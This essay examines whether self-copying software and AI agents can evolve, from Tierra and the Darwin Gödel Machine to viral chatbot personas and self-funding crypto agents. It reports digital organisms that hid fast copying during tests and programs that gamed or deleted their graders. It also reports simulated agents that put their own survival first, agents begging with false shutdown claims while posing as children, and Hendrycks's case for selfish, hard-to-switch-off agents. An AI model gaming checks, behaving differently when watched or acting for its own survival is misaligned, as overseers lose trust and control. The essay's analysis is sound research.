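Researchers were evolving software long before language models could edit code. In some experiments, programs copy themselves and compete for space on a simulated computer. In others, researchers store programs or prompts, score each one, and make new versions from the highest-scoring ones. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare scoring to horse breeding, because a person decides what counts as success. Unscored competition for memory or processor time is closer to natural selection. Most of the impressive results come from scored experiments, but the worry about self-copying agents is mainly about populations that nobody scores.

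### Tierra's parasites

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time. Random errors altered some of them, and when memory filled up, Tierra deleted mostly the oldest programs. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the programs diversified and came to include parasites, as well as programs that benefited each other.

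The best-known parasites had only 45 instructions. They had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Because they were short, they multiplied quickly, but only while there were enough hosts. Programs that resisted the parasites then spread. A bookkeeping agent that dropped its own copying script and used another agent's would be a parasite in the same sense.

Ray gave the programs in Tierra no score, so selection depended only on survival and copying. The programs evolved new ways of getting copied but no other abilities, because nothing else gave them more memory or processor time. New forms appeared quickly at first, but later changes were mostly variations on existing ones.

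### Avida and the value of easy steps

Avida, a later system, gave each program private memory. A program that performed a logical operation on its input received extra processor time, so it copied itself faster. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to test whether selection could produce a complicated function. The hardest function they rewarded, "equals", compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks the positions where they agree. Avida's programs had only one basic logical operation, so "equals" needed a long chain of instructions.

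"Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions, and in none when they rewarded only "equals". Programs that performed the simpler functions left more copies, which kept useful pieces of code in the population until later mutations combined them. Some of the mutations that led to "equals" reduced fitness when they first appeared.

The same should apply to agents whose variants come from small, blind changes. If a routine for recovering unpaid invoices has five steps and earns nothing until all five are in place, selection can't favour variants with only some of the steps. A capable model could avoid this problem by writing all five at once.

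### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and he didn't want faster copying to confuse the results. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Lehman and colleagues report that copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway.

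The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They couldn't plan or know they were being tested, but some mutants happened to stop on those inputs and so survived the test, however fast they copied elsewhere.

Ofria then varied the test inputs to match the ordinary environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage while the experiment ran and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

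A test that removes agents that show a trait favours agents that have the trait but don't show it during the test. Varying the test makes it harder for the trait to go undetected, but Ofria's second attempt shows that this may not be enough.

Experiments that select programs by score can also reward programs that don't do the intended task. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, gave more offspring to programs that passed more tests. One test checked whether a program's output was in the right order, and GenProg produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals.

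### Copying that starts from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random programs that couldn't copy themselves, and set no goal for them. The programs ran in pairs and could overwrite each other's code. Self-copying programs tended to appear even without random mutations, because the programs' changes to one another produced enough variation. Self-copying can therefore begin without a designer, at least among very short programs, though people already build AI agents that can copy files.

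In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) spread 524,288 random 32-byte programs across 32 grids and assigned each grid a formula to calculate. A program that calculated correctly was usually allowed to interact with another program, while one that failed was allowed to 30 per cent of the time. An interaction produced a copy only if the code that ran happened to do the copying.

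The first replicators to take over used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the population could solve fewer formulas, much as Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes. Later replicators needed only a few bytes, because they used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This left room for arithmetic, and the population could solve more formulas again. Rewarding arithmetic sped up the change from the bulky replicators to the compact ones. Agents are unlikely to face such a severe choice between copying and working, since an instruction file has plenty of room for both.

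Progress depended on contact between the grids. Completely separate grids solved only the simplest class of formulas, those whose graph is a straight line. When 5 per cent of meetings could involve a partner from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy formulas spread to grids with harder ones and served as starting points there. Assigning the whole population to one formula at a time was much less successful, even though each formula then had 32 times as many programs. This approach solved at most 15 of the 32 formulas, all of them easy, and giving partial credit for near misses made no significant difference.

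The population solved more of the hard formulas when Cicala and colleagues made the system copy programs exactly and automatically than when programs had to evolve their own copying code. Automatic copying left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic and never damaged a solution.

In some runs, the programs also behaved differently during the arithmetic test, where the researchers penalised long calculations, which they didn't do in ordinary meetings. A part of the processor's memory that held the test number was always zero during meetings, and some programs evolved to check it and stop early if it wasn't zero. Like Ofria's organisms, these programs had evolved to distinguish the test from the rest of their environment, but unlike those organisms, they weren't concealing an ability.

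### Language models as the source of variants

*Evolution through Large Models* used a language model to edit program code, and other researchers later applied the idea to prompts. *Promptbreeder* (2023) and EvoPrompt (Guo et al., 2024) both search for better prompts by having a model rewrite existing ones and scoring the results. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to rewrite a prompt, but people still decide how to score the results.

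*GEPA* (2025) changes only the prompt. It has a model read the record of an attempt and describe what went wrong, which gives more information than a score. Across six tasks it beat GRPO by 6 per cent on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. GRPO, which Qiu and colleagues used for comparison, is a gradient method that changes the model's weights. For some tasks, then, a population that can vary only its instruction files may still have a lot of room to improve, provided something reads the failures and writes the edits.

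### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved the scaffold of a programming agent. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real agents, so the researchers used tests instead. They began with one agent, which had a command window and a simple file editor, and produced 80 new agents as follows:

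1. **Choose a parent.** An archive holds the original agent and every later one that can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely to.
2. **Propose a change.** A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
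3. **Test the child.** The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and in one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to another 140.
4. **Keep or discard it.** The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if the child scores below its parent.

If an agent solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

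1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 11% |

The agent that solves 40 per cent is the most likely parent because nobody has tried to improve it yet. Even the weakest agent has some chance of becoming a parent.

The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered.

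| Procedure | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full procedure | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The setup in the last row resembles Harris's chain of programs, in which each program designs one successor. The separate model still diagnosed each parent's failures and the parent still rewrote its code, but there was no wider population to choose from, and the agents barely improved. With an archive, edits by the original agent alone were enough for 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement didn't depend on agents becoming better at changing themselves.

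Always choosing the best agent also did worse than the full procedure. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so strict selection would probably have ended that lineage.

The researchers report one score for each reduced procedure, so small differences between those rows of the table mean little. The table's Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original, so some of its advantage on those 50 tasks was luck or a close fit to them.

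An evolved scaffold can remain useful when an agent switches to a different model. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot added only about one point with either of two Claude models.

The researchers set fixed rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Later systems vary those rules or let the software change more of itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of whole lineages. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents also lets the software edit its self-modification procedure, with gains in several fields.

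### Evolving against opponents

Unlike a fixed benchmark, rivals and hosting firms in an open environment would respond as agents improve. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI studied a simple version of this contest in *Digital Red Queen* (2026). They used Core War, a 1984 game in which two or more programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and edited the programs.

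A program that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 per cent of human-written opponents on average. With eight attempts, at least one program beat 22.1 per cent of them. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written programs, using 1,000 rounds of editing for each, and together the specialists beat 89.1 per cent. The comparison favours evolution because it had many more attempts. The specialists were also narrow, each beating or tying with only 27.9 per cent of the human-written programs on average.

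In a second experiment, each new program had to do well against the winners of earlier rounds. The programs gradually improved against human opponents they had never faced. Programs from separate runs also behaved increasingly alike, although their code stayed as different as before. If agents evolved in the same way, an investigator searching their files for particular wording might miss a habit that many lineages had acquired independently.

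Keeping a variety of programs improved results, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The software kept the best program of each behavioural type, such as those that occupied a lot of memory, and the programs did worse when Kumar and colleagues kept only the best one overall.

The experiment is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe organisms that must keep evolving just to do as well as before. Scam agents and hosts could likewise go through many rounds of change without the agents surviving longer than before. In the experiment, however, old winners never changed, whereas real opponents would adapt at the same time.

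### Selection or good guesses?

When a language model proposes the changes, a good result may come more from the model than from evolution. To test this, researchers can have the same model write many separate answers on the same budget and keep the best. Keeping the best is one round of selection, so comparing that answer with the evolved result measures what further generations add.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate evolution systems with two simple methods. One sampled programs independently from a model and kept the best. The other showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully and asked for more. In every setting, at least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built evolution system on the same budget. However, the second method is itself a modest form of evolution.

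*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that simple methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two prominent evolution systems, and did worse in the three fields it tested. The two findings are compatible because a simple method can match one system without beating the best.

The way researchers measure the budget strongly affects comparisons between evolution and independent guessing. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 runs and found that allowing each method the same number of proposals gives evolution about six times the computing budget. They then gave each method the same number of tokens and removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution's lead was 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one task, it was 23 to 28 per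 cent.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives better evidence for repeated selection. It compared evolution with independent guessing for producing mobile network control programs, allowing each method 64 proposals per run. Independent guessing gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept finding improvements. But the comparison matched the number of proposals, the practice that Oved and colleagues criticise.

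Many studies don't include a suitable comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving recommendation and ranking systems, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

When the model can already write a good answer within a few attempts, its proposals probably explain most of the gain. Repeated selection matters more when a good answer has to build on earlier partial successes, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A large gain from "evolution" in one of these systems is therefore weak evidence that selection alone would improve a population of self-copying agents.

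### A market with bankruptcies

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested a setup closer to the bookkeeping example. They ran 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied only their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same difficult arithmetic problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt.

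One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token that an agent wrote. In a third set-up, without money, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| | Correct answers at the start | Correct answers at the end | Tokens per answer at the start | Tokens per answer at the end |
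|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection filled one market with prompts that asked for careful working and the token market with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the markets' rules, and the agents didn't remember earlier rounds. The token market paid the same for right and wrong answers, and working through a problem takes tokens, so the agents that saved money by skipping the working also got the arithmetic wrong.

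The random version helps separate selection from the effect of rewriting, as in the Price equation. Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, apparently because the rewritten prompts tended to make agents write out more of their working, although ten runs are too few to rule out chance. With fines, it rose by 57 points, so roughly half of that improvement might have happened without selection. In the token market, selection overcame any tendency towards longer answers, and in eight of ten runs every agent at the end descended from the same founder.

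Selection was much faster here than in the earlier forecast for a variant with a 10 per cent advantage, because the differences in survival were large. At the start of the token market, an average agent lost about 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in its fifth round. An agent that wrote 160 tokens lost 60 units a round and could last until its seventeenth round.

The experiment used one model and one kind of problem. Agents had to make a profit as well as avoid bankruptcy to be copied, because the researchers' software chose each new agent's parent from the five most profitable survivors. Real companies may well copy agents in a similar way, but an agent in this market couldn't spend its own money to make a copy.

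### Birth and death without a score

Some recent experiments with language-model agents set no overall goal. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated society in which agents decide for themselves what to do. *OpenLife* (2026) proposes agents that pursue no fixed objective while using real files and online services. It cites a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. This finding shows how a model's agents behave when resources are scarce, but not that self-preservation became more common because agents inherited it.

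*Genesis* (2026) is a platform for studying evolution without a score, but it evolves small neural networks instead of language-model agents. No published experiment yet seems to combine language-model agents, inherited differences in their files, and births and deaths that depend only on whether agents can keep running and pay for copies. Pilgrim and colleagues could come close by letting any agent with enough money buy a copy of itself, instead of choosing the parents.

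Until someone runs such an experiment, estimates have to rely on scored ones, which give evolution several kinds of help:

| What the laboratory supplies | What an uncontrolled population has instead |
|---|---|
| A stated goal, such as solving more programming tasks | Whatever keeps copies running and multiplying |
| Repeated tests on the same tasks | Different clients, different hosts and a lot of luck |
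| An archive of past variants | Variants that are still running, or whose files somebody kept |
| Cheap failure | Copies that lose their money or their server when they fail |

Removing the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine eliminated nearly all the improvement. About half of the new agents could no longer edit code, and the researchers discarded them. By contrast, an agent paying for its own copies might spend its savings on a defective one and be unable to afford another.

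An uncontrolled population could replace some of this help. Websites that store public code also keep old versions, so an agent could go back to one that had worked. An agent could also test a new instruction file on a few practice invoices before giving it to a copy. In a population of 100,000, many copies could fail with little effect on the rest. But none of this would supply a goal such as honest or accurate bookkeeping.

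## Self-copying code and text already in circulation

Computer viruses have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s, without any researcher scoring them or archiving past versions. If copying and competition were enough to make software better at spreading, the effect should be visible in viruses by now. Two newer kinds of replicator also circulate outside the laboratory. Users pass around texts that make a chatbot take on a particular character, and developers have released agents, expecting them to earn money and reproduce.

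Evidence of evolution in any of these populations has to answer three questions:

1. Do members of the population differ in ways that their copies inherit?
2. Do the differences change how many descendants a member leaves?
3. Does the result accumulate, so that later improvements build on earlier ones in the same lineage?

If changes do not accumulate, a population stops changing once the best existing variant has replaced the others. This would happen among agents that only copy their weight files.

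### Why computer viruses have evolved so little

A computer virus is a program that inserts copies of itself into other files, while a worm travels between machines on its own. In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011), which dates from 2008, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami note that attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. As far as the three researchers knew, people had designed all the new viruses. An earlier review by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford also found no virus that had evolved new functions.

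This is partly because a virus copies itself much as a computer copies any other file, so its descendants are normally identical to it.

When an error does occur, it usually destroys the virus. Many viruses consist of machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a per cent of its content. In research systems such as Avida, whose designers chose an error-tolerant language, several per cent to tens of per cent of changes leave the program working. Ideally, 10 to 40 per cent of changes would be harmless, because a lineage may have to pass through many harmless changes before a useful one occurs.

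Programmers also supply the improvements. If anti-virus software stops a virus, the virus's author can write a new version. Some authors have written viruses that change their appearance each time they copy themselves, but every copy behaves the same way, so anti-virus software that detects this behaviour can stop them all.

Lack of time doesn't explain the result. In a long-running experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. A computer virus that copied itself once a minute would reach that many generations in about three weeks.

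Malicious software as a whole has become much more sophisticated because programmers learn from earlier programs and build on them. This is guided variation, in which people choose the changes. A capable model could choose changes for a population of agents, whose instruction files also tolerate changes much better than machine code does. The history of computer viruses is therefore good evidence that exact copying with rare, blind errors produces very little evolution, but weak evidence about agents that rewrite their own files.

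### Viruses that changed by accident

In the 1990s, virus writers began using *macros*, small programs that people store in Word documents to automate routine work. In *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, the anti-virus researcher Bontchev explains why macro viruses survived damage so well. Word could skip lines that made no sense, the spreading code took up only a few lines, and virus writers often repeated that code in several macros.

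According to Chess's *Mushy Mutating Macros*, nearly all of the more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD arose through simple corruption. About half of NPAD's roughly 100 lines rarely ran and weren't needed for spreading. If half of all random changes left NPAD able to spread, compared with half a per cent for a machine-code virus, the same number of errors would give NPAD a hundred times as many working variants. But a change to a line that rarely runs has little effect on how fast a virus spreads, so most of these changes probably neither helped nor harmed NPAD, like the misspelt comment that descendants of Hintze's program inherited.

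A virus could also change steadily in one direction without selection. The Rapi virus had a bug that left out some of its macros when a user saved a document in the ordinary way. Bontchev describes how Rapi shrank in two steps, from seven macros in an infected document to three, and then stayed the same. Spiegelman's RNA also shrank, but by selection, because shorter molecules copied faster. The bug shrank Rapi whether or not the smaller versions spread better, so the change belongs to the copying term of the Price equation.

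Macro viruses could also combine. Word copied macros by name, so a virus sometimes picked up a macro with the same name that belonged to another virus or to the user. Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, confirms that such combinations existed and spread. Many of them included part of ScanProt, a tool that Microsoft had released against an early macro virus. One of Bontchev's customers downloaded ScanProt because he suspected an infection. He had the Cebu virus, which copied every macro it found, so it spread ScanProt's macros throughout his documents. Cebu tended to accumulate macros as it spread, but it copied whatever was on the computer, whether or not it was useful.

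Anti-virus software occasionally created a new virus by mistake. The virus Dzt consisted of two macros, each able to spread alone. On computers that also had another virus, some anti-virus programs misidentified one of Dzt's macros as part of the other virus and deleted that macro. The remaining macro then spread as a new variant.

Some accidents probably did help a virus. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a damaged version of CIH, a machine-code virus, that could still copy itself but that most anti-virus programs failed to recognise. On protected computers it would have left more descendants than the original, but the paper gives no figures for how far it spread. Such an advantage would last only until anti-virus companies updated their products, after which the lineage would need another lucky accident.

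Chess thought that selection could favour some accidental variants. In a hypothetical example, a virus displays a silly message every March. If a harmless macro from somebody's computer accidentally replaced the macro that displays the message, fewer people would notice the virus and remove it. Chess still expected people to keep writing the most significant new viruses.

A virus infects program files, and a worm is itself a program file, so a virus can infect a worm on the same computer and travel with it to other machines. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reports 40,000 such hybrids among 10 million files. In *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012), the security company Bitdefender extrapolates that share, 0.4 per cent, to about 260,000 hybrids among an estimated 65 million malicious files worldwide.

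These numbers don't show how many hybrids had descendants. The 40,000 files could have come from a few hybrids that multiplied or from thousands of separate accidents. Botezatu argues that anti-virus software might catch only the virus or only the worm, which would help the other survive. According to *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012), the company had no evidence that a hybrid did more damage than the two programs would do separately, although a virus might well spread more easily inside a worm. Bitdefender would have had to compare the growth of infected and uninfected worms over time to demonstrate an advantage.

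### Personas that users pass on as text

A *persona* is the character a chatbot adopts in conversation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that claimed to have awakened, wrote at length about spirals and recursion, and encouraged users to help more such personas appear. Users posted these texts on Reddit, often leaving nearly all the writing to the chatbot.

Two kinds of text could carry a persona into a new conversation. A *seed* is a short prompt that tends to produce a persona of this general type. A *spore* is information about one particular persona that lets a user restart it, much like an agent's instruction files. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found they worked about half the time.

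Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites. The essay gives no exact number of cases, and a search of public posts misses people who kept their personas private. The essay is good evidence that people spread such texts, but it can't show whether one version spread faster than another.

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025. The number jumped at the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind most of the cases. The number fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. This timing suggests that the model mattered at least as much as the texts.

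The major themes also seem to have arisen independently in most cases, which counts against common descent. Some users thought they had discovered these themes themselves and were upset to find other people posting them. If GPT-4o tended to drift towards spirals and recursion, as the models in Perez and colleagues' telephone game drifted towards attractors, two personas could be very similar without either having come from the other.

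Lopez considers it possible that the personas tried to spread, partly because people with very different interests ended up posting about the same subjects, and partly because some personas wrote texts that they said were meant for the training data of future models. But a model can write about its own survival without having a lasting plan to survive, and people decided whether to post what it wrote. Lopez thinks it more likely that the models mostly stumbled on a kind of text that happened to get repeated.

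In a laboratory test, the *persona self replication experiment*, researchers gave an "awakened" persona a more capable model as a helper and access to fine-tuning. The persona successfully directed its own transfer to an ordinary GPT-4o and, with somewhat less accuracy, to Llama-70B. The persona's own list of what to preserve worked better than one the researchers had guided. A persona can therefore direct its own copying with considerable help, but the personas on Reddit relied mainly on users to copy and paste text.

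A reader who commented on Lopez's essay offered a simpler explanation, that people posted the texts because they believed the personas were conscious beings in trouble and wanted to help them. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part but thought that the personas had also given users an inflated sense of importance. The reader was right to ask why people repeat one text and not another, but the answer wouldn't rule out selection. If people repeat the texts that move them most, their enthusiasm gives those texts higher fitness, and the texts become more common, just as pleasing AIs do in Tyler Cowen's argument.

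Users and their chatbots tested seeds before spreading them, so a seed might have worked well because of this testing rather than competition among seeds.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas uses the idea of selection among texts to make predictions. He treats the underlying pattern of information as the replicator and the persona as something like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind even if the text that produced it spread at users' expense. Biological parasites tend to do less harm if they depend on long contact with a healthy host. Douglas expects a similar division among persona texts, with some suited to long private relationships and others to getting users to post as much as possible.

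He predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, he wrote, that would be evidence against strong selection. Researchers could now test this by collecting seeds and spores and tracing which descended from which. A negative result would not be conclusive, because a generation may take days or weeks and few people may be involved, so there may have been too few generations for strains to separate.

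Some readers doubted that the comparison with parasites applied. One argued that the personas don't evolve by natural selection because training produces the model's behaviour. Training does explain why GPT-4o wrote in this style, but users could still select among the texts it wrote. Another reader pointed out that new cases had largely stopped when GPT-4o was withdrawn. This objection is more serious, because a text that spreads well by itself should survive the loss of one model. Lopez did find personas that users had moved to other models, as well as new cases after the withdrawal, so the texts could survive without GPT-4o, but perhaps not in large numbers.

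### Agents meant to earn money and reproduce

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, an agent that has its own cryptocurrency wallet and must pay for its servers and its use of a model. Conway Research, which publishes the software, calls it self-improving and self-replicating and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains that an Automaton with enough profit can copy itself and put money in the copy's wallet, which agents in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't do. A population of Automatons could therefore evolve if their files differed and the copies inherited the differences.

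The announcement did not establish that any Automaton had reproduced. The launch page, as quoted in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter article *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, claimed that the first Automaton was already running and earning, but put reproduction in the future: "when it succeeds, it will reproduce." Even a large number of running Automatons would be weak evidence of reproduction, because anyone can download the public code and start an agent that is not descended from another.

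The cause of any improvement would also be hard to identify. Banyan Hill describes the project as an economic wrapper around existing models such as Claude and GPT, with upgrades when newer versions come out. An Automaton might earn more in its second year mainly because Anthropic or OpenAI had released a better model.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the experiment because it might give an AI system something like a survival instinct. Selection could happen without one, since an Automaton could outnumber its rivals by earning more and spending the profit on copies.

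According to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*, the OpenClaw agent Molty21 used a Bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy access to a model, then set up a second OpenClaw agent, AuTomek. The account comes mainly from the developer, Roland Bewick, but the company that sold the model access also called this the first documented case of an agent buying from it autonomously. AuTomek works on marketing for Alby, the company whose wallet Molty21 used. If AuTomek received new instructions for this job, it may have inherited very little from Molty21. A single new agent also can't show whether one kind of agent leaves more descendants than another.

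OpenClaw agents also meet on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where they form communities, make proposals and disagree with one another. A post on Moltbook could be a replicator if other agents saved it in their files and passed it on, as agents did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Even a popular post doesn't give the agent that wrote it any descendants. To find out whether posts replicate, researchers would have to track whether agents save them in their files and later pass them on.

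Some agents have started helpers while trying to earn money. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports a claim by a developer, Vechen, who told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission to act. Vechen says one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 sub-agents to carry out parts of its work, and won roughly $5 in online contests within 30 hours. A sub-agent becomes a parent in an evolving lineage only if it starts further agents that inherit something from it. Even if the agent had kept winning at the same rate, it would have earned only about $4 a day.

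Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports many messages in which other AI agents ask for $20 and claim they will otherwise be shut down. Some of the agents pretend to be children. Selection could spread such appeals if donations kept the agents running and their copies inherited the wording. But the agents might also beg because they run on similar models or their owners gave them similar instructions. The appeals would be evidence of selection only if the agents that raised more money also left more copies.

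### Does any population pass the test?

| Population | Inherited differences | Effect on the number of descendants | Accumulated improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-code viruses, apart from changes by programmers | Very rare | Plausible in a few cases, such as CIH | None known |
| Word macro viruses, apart from changes by programmers | Many | Plausible in a few cases | None known |
| Worms infected by a virus | Likely, if the worm copied the infected file | Not measured | None known |
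| Persona texts | Yes, in seeds and spores | Plausible, but not measured | Not demonstrated |
| Automatons | Possible by design | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
| Molty21 and AuTomek | Unclear | Only one descendant | None |

No documented population of AI agents outside a laboratory seems to pass all three parts of the test. Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team developed in 2024, has suitable rules. Its agents, which run on a blockchain, must make money and reproduce or die out. But an agent might make money mainly because people happened to be excited about the project that week, an advantage its offspring wouldn't inherit.

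The lack of a clear case is weak evidence about what may happen later, because so little time has passed. If Automatons had copied themselves once a month since February 2026, they would have gone through about eight generations by October. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage would have grown from 1 per cent of the population to only about 2 per cent, and in a small population nobody could distinguish that from drift.

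Better records would make a real case easier to recognise. Researchers know about NPAD's 70 variants because anti-virus companies collected samples and named each variant. Hosting firms and model providers could similarly save the instruction files of self-copying agents they shut down and record which agent had started which. With even a few hundred such files, all dated, researchers could see whether the agents with the most descendants shared an inherited difference, and whether their descendants had added to it.

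## Who does the selecting

Even agents that cover their own costs depend on decisions by people. Hosting firms close accounts, customers choose whom to pay, and owners copy the agents they like. If people largely decide which agents multiply, they could favour honest and obedient ones, much as dog breeders favour gentle dogs. Hendrycks expects competition to push people towards worse choices, while his critics think he has confused selective breeding with natural selection. Agents that copy themselves are a hard case for both sides, because they can multiply without anyone deciding they should.

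### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The first premise rests on competition between companies and between countries. In a story Hendrycks labels as fictional, companies give agents increasingly important work because agents cost less than employees. People check the agents' output at first, but stop to save money after months or years without a serious mistake. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. The losers then copy the winners' agents, so a successful design spreads beyond the company that built it.

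Hendrycks's idea of copying is much broader than duplicating an agent's files. In his account, a new AI system inherits from an old one if it imitates the old one's behaviour, or if developers reuse the old one's architecture or training data. His argument would therefore apply even if no agent ever copied itself.

He also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could read. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the makers of language models have discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. These examples are good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but they don't show that the newer systems were more selfish.

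Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon disappear. Now suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps. Similarly, a company is more likely to replace an agent that it can easily switch off than one that has become part of its payroll, accounts and customer service.

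Animals sometimes help one another, mostly when they are related or can expect a favour in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people from agents that were better than humans at everything.

His claim that several generations of AI could pass in minutes doesn't fit well with the rest of his argument. In his own story, a company watches an agent produce good advertisements for a year before giving it more freedom, and selection by companies can't happen faster than companies make decisions.

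### Agents that spend money on copies

In Hendrycks's argument, firms and militaries do most of the selecting, by adopting agents they expect to gain from. If a bookkeeping agent spent a tenth of its earnings on copies of itself, its owner would probably notice the missing money and delete the agent. But in a population of agents that copy themselves, this spending is how they multiply.

Hendrycks needs a long argument to show that firms will unintentionally favour selfish agents. Among self-copying agents, selection directly favours those that spend on copies, as long as the copies can support themselves. Both of his premises are therefore easier to defend for these agents than for the commercial products he had in mind. But a selfish agent isn't necessarily dangerous, since one that did honest accounting work and spent all its profit on copies might harm nobody.

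### The comparison with dog breeding

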